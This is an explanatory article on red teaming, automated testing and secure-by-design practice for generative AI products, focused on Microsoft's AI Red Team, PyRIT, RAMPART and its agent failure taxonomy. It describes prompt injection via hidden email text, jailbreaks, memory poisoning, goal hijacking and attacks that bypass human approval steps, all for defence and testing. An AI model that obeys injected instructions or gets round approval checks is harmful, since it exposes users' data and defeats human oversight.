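# Red teaming, automated testing and secure-by-design architecture in generative AI products at large vendors

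## What the three practices are and when they happen

Generative AI products are software built around a model that produces text, images, code or speech on request. They include chat assistants, coding tools, and AI features in search engines, browsers and operating systems. Large vendors such as Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple rely on three practices to make these products safe enough to release. In red teaming, people, often helped by software, attack a system as an adversary or a careless user would, to find its failures before others do. In automated testing, software runs many test inputs against a system and scores the results, repeatably and without a person reading each one. In secure-by-design architecture, the vendor builds protection into the product's structure and default settings, so that safety does not depend on the customer or on a later patch.

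All three practices apply to the whole product, which includes the model, its tools, the data it can reach, its interface, and the permissions that determine what it may do on a user's behalf. The same model can be used in a chat window, where the worst result is a bad answer, or in an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as sending mail, running code or using a browser. In a 2023 description of its red team's work, Microsoft distinguished attacks on a base model such as GPT-4 from attacks on an application built on it, because attacks on the whole application expose failures that tests of the model alone miss.

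### Why ordinary software tests fall short

An ordinary software test checks that an input produces the output the programmer expects. A calculator that returns 4 for 2 + 2 will keep doing so until someone changes the code, so one passing test is enough until then. A language model usually picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) partly by chance, so it can refuse a request on one run and give a harmful answer to the same request on the next. Microsoft's testers therefore attack in several rounds and try to measure how often a failure occurs. Developers also keep revising the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, and in Microsoft's experience AI applications change faster than traditional software. Any such change can bring back an old fault.

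A harder problem comes from the way a language model receives its input. Most software keeps commands separate from the data they act on, and engineers took decades to learn how to enforce that separation. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the telephone network as an early case. Control signals once travelled over the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. This stopped working when AT&T redesigned its switches and moved the signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for a name or a date. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine receives the command and the user's text separately and never treats the text as a command.

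Language models have no equivalent fix. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any web page the user wants summarised as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line of text telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve the application. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system reads and follows instructions hidden in an email, web page or document. Microsoft calls it cross-prompt injection, or XPIA. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, only a way to add text to something it will read.

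David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks it quite possible that developers will never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He therefore advises treating a model as "inherently confusable" and limiting what it can do when confused. Nobody has proved that a fix is impossible, and research on one continues, but a vendor that ships an agent today has to plan as though no fix will arrive.

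### Red teaming, testing and their neighbours

Red teaming began in military exercises. During the Cold War, American planners had a red team play the Soviet side and attack the plans of their own, blue side. By the 1970s the US Air Force was using specialists, then called tiger teams, to break into its own shared computers, and companies later did the same with their networks. Microsoft set up a red team for AI systems in 2018, and in 2020 it released Counterfit, a tool that automates security tests of AI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records a public commitment AI companies made in July 2023 to red-team all major public releases of the new models it covered, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber attacks and the use of tools.

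The term "red teaming" broadened as it moved from traditional security to AI. A traditional red team mostly plays a malicious intruder, while an AI red team also plays ordinary users who come across harmful content by accident, and it checks for stereotyping and invented facts as well as data theft.

A penetration test is narrower. Testers look for exploitable faults in the conventional parts of a system, such as servers, logins and access controls, within an agreed scope. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an open guide for security staff, treats it as separate from tests that simulate attacks on the model, which it classes as part of AI red teaming. But the term is used loosely, even in this guide, whose "penetration testing" plan for agents starts with prompt injection.

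Automated testing is closely related to benchmarking, which uses a fixed set of tasks and a common scoring rule to compare models. A benchmark score cannot cover the particular mailbox, tools and permissions of one product. Fixed lists of attacks also become outdated. A product that withstands every attack on a list may still be vulnerable to a new one, such as an adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the defence it faces. A simple program can detect some failures from the traces they leave, but others need an automated grader, a program, usually another language model, that classifies test outputs as failures or not. Graders make mistakes, so a person has to check a sample of their results.

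A content filter is a component of the product that inspects inputs or outputs during use and blocks whatever it classes as harmful. Red teamers try to get past it. In an audit, someone independent of the team that did the work checks records and controls against a stated standard. An auditor may confirm that a vendor ran every test it promised and still not know whether a new attack would succeed. Vendors also do some of this checking in-house. In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, Grzelak, Olive and Pande (2025) of Google describe "security assurance" as verifying that protections operate as intended. They list red teaming as one of its four main functions, alongside vulnerability management, threat intelligence, and detection and response.

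### What secure by design requires

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published their statement of secure by design, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, in April 2023 and expanded it in October. The agencies wanted to change manufacturers' habit of shipping software with faults, then leaving customers to install patches and work through "hardening guides" at their own expense. Under the statement's three principles, a manufacturer should take ownership of its customers' security outcomes, be open about its vulnerabilities and accountable for them, and have senior executives who treat security as a business priority.

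In secure-by-design architecture, engineers start work before any code exists. They assess the likely threats and write a threat model for the specific product, describing who might attack, what they could access, what they want and what harm would follow. The engineers also plan for defence in depth, several independent protections in series, so an attack must get through all of them.

"Secure by default" is the part of secure by design that concerns how a product is configured when it reaches the customer. The important protections are already on, at no extra charge, and the product clearly warns anyone who switches them off of the danger. CISA compares this to seat belts in new cars. A mail program that can open attachments in a sealed-off area has a protective design, but it is not secure by default if the customer has to turn that feature on. The agencies concede that products built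 to their principles will still have vulnerabilities, and they state that the principles apply to AI, though some of the practices may need changing.

Guidance specific to AI followed in November 2023. NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* cover four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. CISA (2023) counted 23 cybersecurity organisations behind the text. The acknowledged contributors include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Apple. The design chapter matters most for a product that acts on a user's behalf. Providers should restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger, apply least privilege (access only to what the task needs), make the most secure settings the default and have users opt in to riskier capabilities. They should also take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, who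 can rarely inspect the model. The later chapters, summarised in ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence*, add that providers should release a system only after an evaluation such as benchmarking and red teaming, tell users about known limitations, and treat a major update like a new version.

All of this is advice, and later work has extended it. CISA collected voluntary pledges from manufacturers and counted more than 200 signatories by May 2025. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) went further and wrote a formal standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which sets out 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. The standard builds on the 2023 guidelines and a UK government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European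 standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI itself calls it the first global standard of its kind in *A world first* (2026). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

ETSI's documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers *shall* ensure that every system has gone through security testing before release, and *shall* give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. They *should* use independent testers and repeat the testing after a major update, but since these are only recommendations, a vendor could meet the testing requirements with one round of tests by its own staff.

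In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has mostly extended its existing catalogues. It has adapted its secure software development framework to generative AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists a taxonomy of attacks on AI and defences against them, which became final in March 2025. Each overlay is a selection of controls from NIST's general security catalogue, tailored to a particular kind of AI system. NIST proposes overlays for assistants, single agents and groups of agents. These were still plans as of January 2026, when NIST (2026) had a draft outline for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and placed the generative AI volume after it.

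### An email assistant from design to monitoring

Suppose a vendor wants to sell an assistant that reads a user's email, summarises it, and drafts and sends replies. The product and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow the guidance above.

**Design review.** Product engineers and a security engineer begin with the threat model. One possible attacker is the user, who might want the assistant to write a thousand fraudulent messages. That would take a jailbreak, an input a user gives a model to make it produce what its safety training should refuse. A stranger is a worse threat, because anyone can send the user an email with instructions hidden in white text on a white background. The instructions might be to find the latest password-reset message and forward it. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden text and can follow it, which is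 called prompt injection.

The team now has to choose what the assistant may do. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's message can no longer send mail. The rule is strong because ordinary code enforces it, whatever the model outputs. However, it also blocks much of what people want from an email assistant, which is answering strangers. The team might instead require a confirmation screen that shows the recipient and full text before anything is sent, and ship the sending function switched off until the user opts in. It might add a filter for injected instructions as another layer. A line in the system prompt that forbids forwarding passwords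 would be a poor substitute, because an injection can override it. The review produces a threat model, a list of permissions with a reason for each, and a record of the risks the team accepted.

**Automated tests.** Test engineers then write 200 attack emails and run each one ten times, for 2,000 attempts. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the real product, and to send each attack along the route that untrusted data would take. Here that means delivering real emails to a test mailbox. Success is easy to detect because the mail log shows whether a message went to the attacker's address. If an attack has a subtler goal, such as producing a summary that misleads the user, the engineers need an automated grader.

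The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, for a stated set of attacks and number of tries. If 30 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 1.5 percent. Very different faults can produce that same rate. Three of the emails may work every time, which points to specific holes that engineers can study and close. Or 30 of the 200 emails may each work once in ten tries, in which case 15 percent of the attacks are dangerous to a user who receives them often enough. A low rate per attempt may still mean a high risk in use, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1.5 percent, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though this is only a rough guide because real attempts are seldom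 fully independent.

The engineers also run ordinary mail through the assistant, because a product that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. This stage produces a table of attack success rates by type of attack, along with the share of legitimate requests that the assistant wrongly blocked.

**Red teaming.** People who did not build the product, perhaps including outside specialists, now try to break it, starting from what the automated tests missed. One tester finds that the assistant will not forward the password-reset message but will paste it into a calendar invitation addressed to the attacker, a route nobody listed in the design review. Another sends so many harmless confirmation requests that a tired user approves the twentieth without reading it. Each finding goes into a report with the steps to reproduce it and how often it worked, since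 a single pass or fail means little for a system whose output varies.

Engineers then repair the fault, and CISA and its partners want manufacturers to remove the whole class of fault. Here, that means putting every tool that can send text out of the account under the same permission check, rather than just blocking that one calendar message. The red team's calendar attack then becomes a regression test in the automated suite, rerun after every change to detect whether the repaired fault has returned.

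**Release decision.** A manager who is accountable for the risk decides whether to ship. The tests cannot show that the product is safe. If attacks truly succeeded 1 percent of the time, 300 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty, and those attempts would cover only the attacks the team thought of. The manager can release the assistant, release it without the sending function, offer it to a small group first, or hold it back. David C advises that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

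This step leaves as evidence a signed decision with the known limitations attached, some of which the vendor should pass on to customers. The underlying model's developer may have published a system card, which reports the model's tests, results and safeguards at release. Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) may also have examined the model. Neither the developer nor the government testers will have tested this vendor's mailbox permissions unless their tests covered the product itself.

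**Monitoring.** After release, operations and security staff take over and log what the assistant reads and which tools it calls. An attacker usually needs several attempts to perfect an injection, so a run of failed tool calls from one account can give early warning. ETSI requires the logging but only recommends that operators analyse the logs. It also requires a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities, so that outside researchers know whom to tell. When a report is confirmed, the team revisits the threat model and adds another regression test. When the underlying model is replaced with a new version, the engineers have to rerun the whole suite, because the rates they measured apply only to the old version.

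## Microsoft's AI Red Team and the products it attacked

Microsoft's AI Red Team is a central group of testers who attack the company's AI products before customers can use them. The team describes this work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). From 2021 to October 2024, it ran more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Some were models, which customers typically reach directly through a cloud service. The rest were systems, which build a model into an app, a plugin or a copilot, Microsoft's term for an AI assistant. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45 percent of the products were apps and features, 24 percent were models, 16 percent were plugins and 15 percent were copilots. About three quarters were therefore systems.

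In its early years the team looked for conventional security faults and for inputs that made older machine-learning models misclassify things. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that its tools and methods stopped working when it got access to GPT-4 in 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT. The testers also had to rethink who might attack, since someone with no technical skill could now cause harm by typing. The team now includes specialists in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology as well as security engineers, and between them its members are fluent in 17 languages.

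The team's workload grew from 67 operations in 2024 (Microsoft, *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, 2025) to more than 100 in 2025 (Microsoft, *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, 2026). If the paper uses the same definition of an operation, most of the 80 it covers probably took place in 2024, so its lessons come from less than a year of intensive work and the slower period before it.

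### Who repairs the faults and who approves the release

The red team identifies risks but doesn't repair them. That job stays with the product teams, which have the resources to do it. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, compares her team to an "indicator light" on a car, and the product developers and platform security staff to the mechanics. Other groups systematically measure how common a fault is. This separation helps because the people who find a fault have no stake in calling it minor, but it also means the red team depends on others to act on its findings.

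Microsoft's development of its Phi family of small language models shows how the groups work together. The model team trained the models on safety data, ran automated evaluations to pick release candidates, and passed those candidates to the red team. It then used the red team's findings to build safety data for the next round. After several rounds, Microsoft measured an average 75 percent reduction in harmful content from the Phi-3 models.

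A later model, Phi-4 Multimodal, accepts speech, and testers found that it inferred personal characteristics, such as a speaker's personality or country of origin, on 27 percent of test prompts. Adding a system message that prohibited these inferences cut the rate to 0.4 percent. But Microsoft released the model openly, and a developer who leaves out the message presumably loses the protection. A fix inside the model would have better met the secure-by-default standard.

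Whether the red team can block a release is harder to establish. Its work informs senior executives, according to Microsoft Research, but a separate process governs releases. In it, specialists in responsible AI (Microsoft's term for preventing harmful, unfair or unsafe behaviour) review each product team's risk management and can set further requirements. Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies* quotes a 2023 Microsoft statement describing a review by a joint board with OpenAI, then Microsoft's own safety review of the model as used in a product. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention no power to stop a release. The public evidence suggests that the team advises the people who decide, but it doesn't settle whether an unfixed finding would keep a product off the market.

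The central team also can't attack every product. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release from July 2025 to June 2026, while the red team ran about 100 operations in 2025. The periods differ slightly and one operation can cover several products, but the team can have attacked only a small share of what Microsoft reviewed. Microsoft reserves the central team for its highest-risk systems and has product teams red-team their own work using the central team's tools and guidance. A statement that Microsoft red-teamed a product can therefore mean either that independent specialists attacked it or that the people who built it tested it.

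### Planning backwards from harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every attack with the same scheme. The *system* is the model or product under test. The *actor* is the person the testers imitate, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user with no bad intent. *Tactics* are the broad stages of an attack, such as scouting the target, and *techniques* are the methods used at each stage. Where possible, the team takes both from public catalogues of attacks kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The *weakness* is the fault that lets the attack work, and the *impact* is the resulting harm.

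Impact is the last part of the scheme, but the testers start their planning with it. They ask what harm the product could do where people will use it, then work back to the ways that harm could happen. The same model might help someone write fiction in one product and summarise patient records in another. A list of attacks on the model would be identical for both, although a false summary of a patient's record could do far more damage than a bad short story.

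The testers also consider what the model can do. A large model may be able to read instructions written in base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, so an attacker might use the encoding to disguise a request. A small model may not understand base64, in which case testing it for this attack would waste time. When the team tested the Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, which made them more useful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

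Testers who plan from impact can only work back from harms they have thought of, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that real-world harm is often difficult to anticipate. Open-ended attacks and user reports are still needed to find the harms that testers miss.

### An outdated video component and a biased image generator

Two of the paper's five case studies show how far the scheme stretches. Bullwinkel and colleagues name neither product.

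| Part of the scheme | Video-processing application | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| System | An application that uses generative AI to process video | A model that turns text into images |
| Actor | A malicious user | An average user |
| Tactics and techniques | Scan the services, exploit one that is open to the public, gain extra privileges | Ordinary access to the model |
| Weakness | Server-side request forgery in an outdated component | Bias in the model |
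| Impact | Unauthorised access to internal resources | Images that reinforce gender stereotypes |

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf. The server sits inside the company's network, so it may be able to reach machines that the attacker can't contact from outside. Here the fault was in an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. An attacker could upload a specially made file to get the service to return details of internal resources, and might then gain further privileges. The fault did not involve the AI model, so a team that tested only the model's answers would have missed it.

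The engineers updated FFmpeg, which removed the known fault. They also moved it to an isolated environment where it could not reach network resources. The isolation should limit what an attacker can do with any similar fault found in FFmpeg later.

The image generator case involved no attacker. The testers wrote prompts that described people without giving their gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand. The repetition matters because a single image of a male boss and a female secretary is almost no evidence of bias. If the model were equally likely to draw the boss as a woman or a man, 50 images would usually contain between 18 and 32 female bosses, so 5 would be strong evidence of a skew but 22 would not.

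Bullwinkel and colleagues print four representative images but not the counts, so readers can't tell how strong the bias was. They also don't say what result would have been acceptable. Counting images can't settle whether a fair generator should show men and women equally, match the actual workforce, or do something else, so someone has to decide. No similar debate is needed over whether strangers should have access to a company's internal servers.

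Microsoft gives both kinds of fault to one team. *3 takeaways* (2025), the Microsoft post that introduced the paper, presents the team as one of the first in the industry to cover both security and responsible AI. Siva Kumar told Susanna Ray, writing for Microsoft, that the two are "different facets of the same coin". The best practical argument for combining them is that a single attack can involve both. According to Siva Kumar's column, people use jailbreaks to make AI systems delete database tables as well as to get offensive text. A specialist in harmful content might notice only that the model broke its rules and miss the security risk, while a network specialist might never have tried the jailbreak.

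The two kinds of fault still need different evidence. A tester can usually reproduce a conventional security fault, explain it and judge how serious it is. When a prompt produces harmful text, the tester may not know how often it will do so again, why it worked or which similar prompts would work too. People may also disagree about whether the text is harmful. An automated grader can recognise hate speech fairly well, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found graders less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they used human experts. Siva Kumar concedes that the industry is better at handling security failures than psychological harm. Having one team look for both kinds of fault makes it easier to find attacks that combine them, but it doesn't remove that difference in skill.

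### Where benchmarks fall short

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking. A benchmark misses the risks particular to one product, and it measures only harms already defined, so it can't cover a new harm that appears when a model gains a new ability. Red teamers can look for both, but this takes far more human effort and produces results that are harder to compare.

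The team's main example is a test of whether a model could automate scams. The testers wrote a jailbreak that assured the model nobody would be harmed and gave it information about persuasion. They then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so it could hold a spoken conversation. A fixed list of written questions would not have tested this combination. The team showed that someone could build such a system from readily available parts. But the paper doesn't report any trial measuring how often people fell for it, so the case is better evidence that a new kind of risk exists than of how large that risk is.

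The image generator test was very close to benchmarking, because the testers sent a fixed set of prompts 50 times each and counted the results. It was still red teaming because they chose the prompts for a particular product and a harm they suspected. If engineers kept the prompts and reran them on every new version, they would have a small benchmark. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that red-team findings can help others create benchmarks. Within Microsoft, partner teams run the established safety benchmarks, while the red team looks for what those tests leave out. The Phi developers needed both, because red teamers found new problems and repeated measurements showed whether a fix had worked.

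### Simple attacks and sophisticated ones

Much academic research on attacking AI uses gradients. The attacker calculates how small changes to an input would alter the model's output, then uses the result to search for an input that produces the output they want. This method can produce an adversarial suffix, a string of text added to a request to get past the model's safety training. The calculations take a lot of computing power and typically require full access to the model, which most commercial services don't give.

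In Microsoft's red-team operations, basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. In one test, a model that accepted text and images usually refused a harmful request typed as text, but often complied when testers overlaid the same kind of instruction on an image. The attack required no knowledge of the model's internals.

Another operation combined several simple steps to attack a whole system. The testers first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to learn which internal functions the system had. They then used an indirect prompt injection to get it to write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote all the injections by hand, and succeeded because they understood how the parts of the product fitted together, which an attack optimised against the model alone would not have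 revealed.

Some of the evidence comes from outside Microsoft. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 web pages that had apparently fooled a phishing detector. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping images and stretching company logos. Siva Kumar's team also searched 4chan, Reddit, Discord, X and other sites where people trade jailbreaks. He writes in his column that adversarial suffixes did not appear there, while Bullwinkel and colleagues say only that handmade jailbreaks circulate much more widely than suffixes.

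This evidence supports testing simple attacks first, but it doesn't show that sophisticated ones are harmless. The phishing detector was not a generative model, and the image case has no reported success rates. The paper doesn't compare simple and gradient-based attacks on the same target with the same budget. Online forums show only the methods people are willing to share, and a well-funded attacker has good reason to keep a working method private. Microsoft still prepares for sophisticated attacks and has extended its Prompt Shields filter to detect adversarial suffixes.

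According to the paper, attackers have little reason to try harder methods while jailbreaks remain easy. That reason weakens if vendors block the easy methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect security work to continue indefinitely for much the same reason, with defenders trying to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Testers therefore need to keep revising their assumptions about which attacks are realistic. The team uses PyRIT, its open-source automation framework, to cover more of these attacks than people could by hand.

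### How agents fail

In April 2025 Microsoft published a taxonomy of agent failures. The red team drew on its own tests of Microsoft's agents, consulted groups across the company and interviewed outside practitioners. It sorted the failures into security and safety, and separated those unique to agents from older problems that agents make more likely or more serious. Its worked example was memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information or instructions in an agent's memory. The agent may recall and act on them long after the attack. Microsoft suggested requiring outside validation before an agent could change its memory.

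Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026. In *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the red team describes the first version as largely forward-looking and bases the second on twelve months of attacks on deployed agents. The results confirmed some predictions and contradicted others, but the post doesn't identify which were wrong.

The technology had also changed, as agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into products. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the usual way to connect models to outside tools. In 2025, researchers published 99 entries for MCP-related software in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In January 2026, developers quickly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and an audit soon after its launch found 512 vulnerabilities.

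The revision adds seven categories:

- Agentic supply chain compromise: a plugin, prompt template or tool description from outside contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour, without any change to its program code.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different final goal.
- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent coordinating the work doesn't check.
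- Computer-use visual attack: something on the screen looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for the agent.
- Session context contamination: information introduced early in a long session biases later decisions, although no single step looks suspicious.
- MCP or plugin abuse: a malicious tool exploits the trust built into the connection, for example by overriding the behaviour of a trusted tool.
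- Capability or architecture disclosure: an agent reveals details of its tools, instructions or approval rules that help an attacker plan.

Several of these would be hard to find by testing a model's answers one at a time. Session contamination, for example, is visible only across a whole session, and most of the systems the team tested had no way to examine one. Disclosure matters more in an agent than in a chatbot for a similar reason. A leaked system prompt may only embarrass a chatbot's maker, but in many of the team's most damaging attacks on agents, leaked details like these made the next step possible.

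Many agents ask a person to approve certain actions, a protection that was already in the first taxonomy. The most important finding is that the red team bypassed this approval more consistently than it exploited any other failure. In several engagements, an attack ran to completion with no human involvement after the agent began work, and led to serious outcomes such as data theft. Microsoft now advises developers to treat approval as a security control in its own right. Fixed rules should decide when the agent asks, riskier and less reversible actions should need stronger approval, and the person should see a description based on the actual operation instead of the agent's own account of it.

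Microsoft's post says approval steps failed at "very high frequency" and prompt injection and memory poisoning occurred at "high frequency", but it doesn't give the number of attempts or successes, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate. They also can't tell whether approval failed in most products or repeatedly in a few, whether it is improving, or whether Microsoft's agents do better than another vendor's. The ranking may also partly reflect where the testers concentrated their attacks. A team that plans backwards from serious harm has good reason to attack the approval step, since that is often the last barrier before a serious action.

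Microsoft could have published how many engagements tested an approval step and in how many of those the step failed. These counts would have revealed little to attackers and been much more informative to customers than "very high". There is a case for leaving out a single percentage, because the engagements had different targets and methods and, according to the 2026 transparency report, Microsoft's own researchers have found significant problems with the validity of common red-team metrics.

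Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and manages calendars in Microsoft's office software, became generally available in June 2026. It asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It also flags suspected prompt injections and stays within the user's own permissions. That permission limit is looser than David C's rule for the email assistant, under which a model that has read a stranger's text should have only the stranger's privileges. The taxonomy findings don't show that Cowork's approvals fail, because Microsoft doesn't name the products it tested. Microsoft reports that Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection in the company's own evaluations, but it doesn't give the rates or the baseline.

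## Microsoft's RAMPART and the automation of red-team findings

A red team's report describes a product at the time of the attack, and later changes can undo the fixes. In May 2026 Microsoft released two open-source tools that address this. RAMPART lets engineers turn a finding into a test that runs again after every change. Clarity helps them question a design before anyone writes code for it. Both came from Microsoft's AI Red Team, and the company had already used them internally, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*.

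### From discovery to a permanent test

Microsoft built RAMPART on PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, which it published in 2024 to automate the search for new faults. PyRIT starts from a store of prompts that state an attacker's goals. Converters rewrite those prompts, for instance by translating them or encoding them in base64, so that a filter may not recognise them. An attack strategy then sends the prompts to the target, either in one message or over a conversation in which each message depends on the last reply. Scorers check whether the attack worked. Testers can combine these parts freely, so 50 prompts, 10 converters and 4 strategies give 2,000 attacks.

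Microsoft also offers PyRIT as a service called the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The public preview (Microsoft, 2025) has more than 20 attack strategies and can run without programming. It tests agents for leaks of sensitive data, forbidden actions, departures from the assigned task, and indirect prompt injection. For an injection test, the service pairs an ordinary request with an email or document, inserts an attack into that text, and passes the text to the agent through a simulated tool. It then checks whether the agent carried out the attack. Simulated tools are quick and safe, but they bypass the real mail server and its filters, so the deployed product may behave differently.

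RAMPART is for engineers who are still building an agent, whereas security researchers use PyRIT mainly to attack a finished system from outside. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity*, engineers write RAMPART tests in pytest, a framework that many Python programmers already use. The tests run in continuous integration (CI), the automated checks on each proposed change to the code. A failed safety test can block the change, like any other failed test. An engineer who gives the agent a new tool can add a safety test for it in the same change.

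### A test for the email assistant

A RAMPART test for the invented email assistant's calendar fault, in which it pasted a password-reset message into an invitation addressed to the attacker, could work like this:

1. The test fills a mailbox with ordinary messages, a password-reset email containing a made-up code, and the attacker's email with its hidden instructions.
2. An adapter, a short piece of code that connects RAMPART to the assistant, asks for a summary of the morning's mail.
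3. The assistant reads the mail and may call its tools. The adapter records each call and its contents.
4. An evaluator, the code that judges the result, searches the record. The run fails if any call sends the code to an outside address.
5. RAMPART repeats the run and compares the number of failures with the limit the engineers set. If there are too many, CI blocks the change.

The evaluator checks the tool calls because the reply is poor evidence of what the assistant did. The assistant might produce a good summary after sending the invitation, or quote the attacker's instructions without following them. Engineers can combine several evaluators with "and", "or" and "not". This test covers every tool that can send text, so it would also catch a leak that didn't go through the calendar.

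The adapter should connect to the whole agent, which Anthropic describes in its engineering guidance as the model and its harness working together. The harness is the software that passes inputs to the model and runs its tool calls.

An engineer could pass this test by disabling the calendar. RAMPART therefore also accepts harmless scenarios. A companion test might prompt the assistant to invite a colleague to lunch, and pass only if the assistant sends the invitation.

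A single attack email would still be a weak test, because a fix might block only its exact wording. Siva Kumar told Help Net Security that Microsoft's incident responders used RAMPART to generate 100 variants of one reported vulnerability, then tested their fixes against all of them. He said work that would have taken experts weeks now takes hours. This is Microsoft's own estimate, and he didn't say how many variants worked before or after the fixes.

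CI normally runs only when a team changes its own code, so a team that uses a model hosted by another vendor also needs scheduled runs to catch faults in new versions of that model. Microsoft's Foundry service supports scheduled runs.

### What "safe in at least 80 percent of runs" allows

RAMPART can run a test several times and apply a rule to the results. Microsoft's example is that an action "must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs". With ten runs, an agent passes if it fails no more than twice. If it truly fails with probability *p* on each independent run, its chance of passing is

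(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ + 45*p*²(1 − *p*)⁸

The three terms are the chances of exactly zero, one and two failures. For an agent that fails one time in ten, they are 35, 39 and 19 percent, so it passes about 93 percent of the time. The table compares this rule with two others.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing: at least 8 of 10 safe | Chance of passing: at least 80 of 100 safe | Chance of passing: all 10 safe |
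|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | over 99% | 90% |
| 10% | 93% | over 99% | 35% |
| 20% | 68% | 56% | 11% |
| 30% | 38% | 2% | 3% |

With more runs, the test is more likely to catch an agent that fails 30 percent of the time, but also more likely to pass one that fails 10 percent of the time, because the 80 percent rule permits that rate. A repaired fault could therefore return at a rate of one in ten and usually go unnoticed, although Microsoft promised in its announcement that a finding encoded in RAMPART "never silently regresses".

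The 80 percent figure is an example, and the right limit depends on the harm. A team might accept it for a summary that sometimes runs too long. It would be far too loose for the password test, since an attacker who succeeds one time in five has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once with five emails.

A stricter rule has drawbacks too. Suppose a product has 20 tests, each of which must be safe in all ten runs, and the agent fails 1 percent of runs. CI would block about 87 percent of changes, including changes unrelated to safety. Engineers would be tempted to rerun failed tests until they passed, which would weaken the rule. With three tries at one of these tests, an agent that fails 10 percent of runs would have a 72 percent chance of passing.

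A team can instead ask how high the failure rate could be, given the results. If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The failure rate could therefore still be about 1 percent. When the number of clean runs is large, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by that number. Ten clean runs give an upper bound of 26 percent, which is very little assurance. A sensible compromise would be a few runs on every change, to catch large faults quickly, and several hundred before a release.

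The bound covers only the attacks the team sampled. If all 300 runs used the same email, the result applies to that email. If the team used 30 emails ten times each, the runs aren't fully independent, and the bound for new emails of the same kind is looser than 1 percent. *What Did We Actually Measure* (Batalis, 2026) treats safety evaluations as laboratory experiments, whose results hold for the conditions tested and need further evidence to be extended beyond them. An attack success rate can also mislead if the test prompts are irrelevant to the product. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot tested with prompts that have nothing to do with banking.

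### Refusal rates and single prompts

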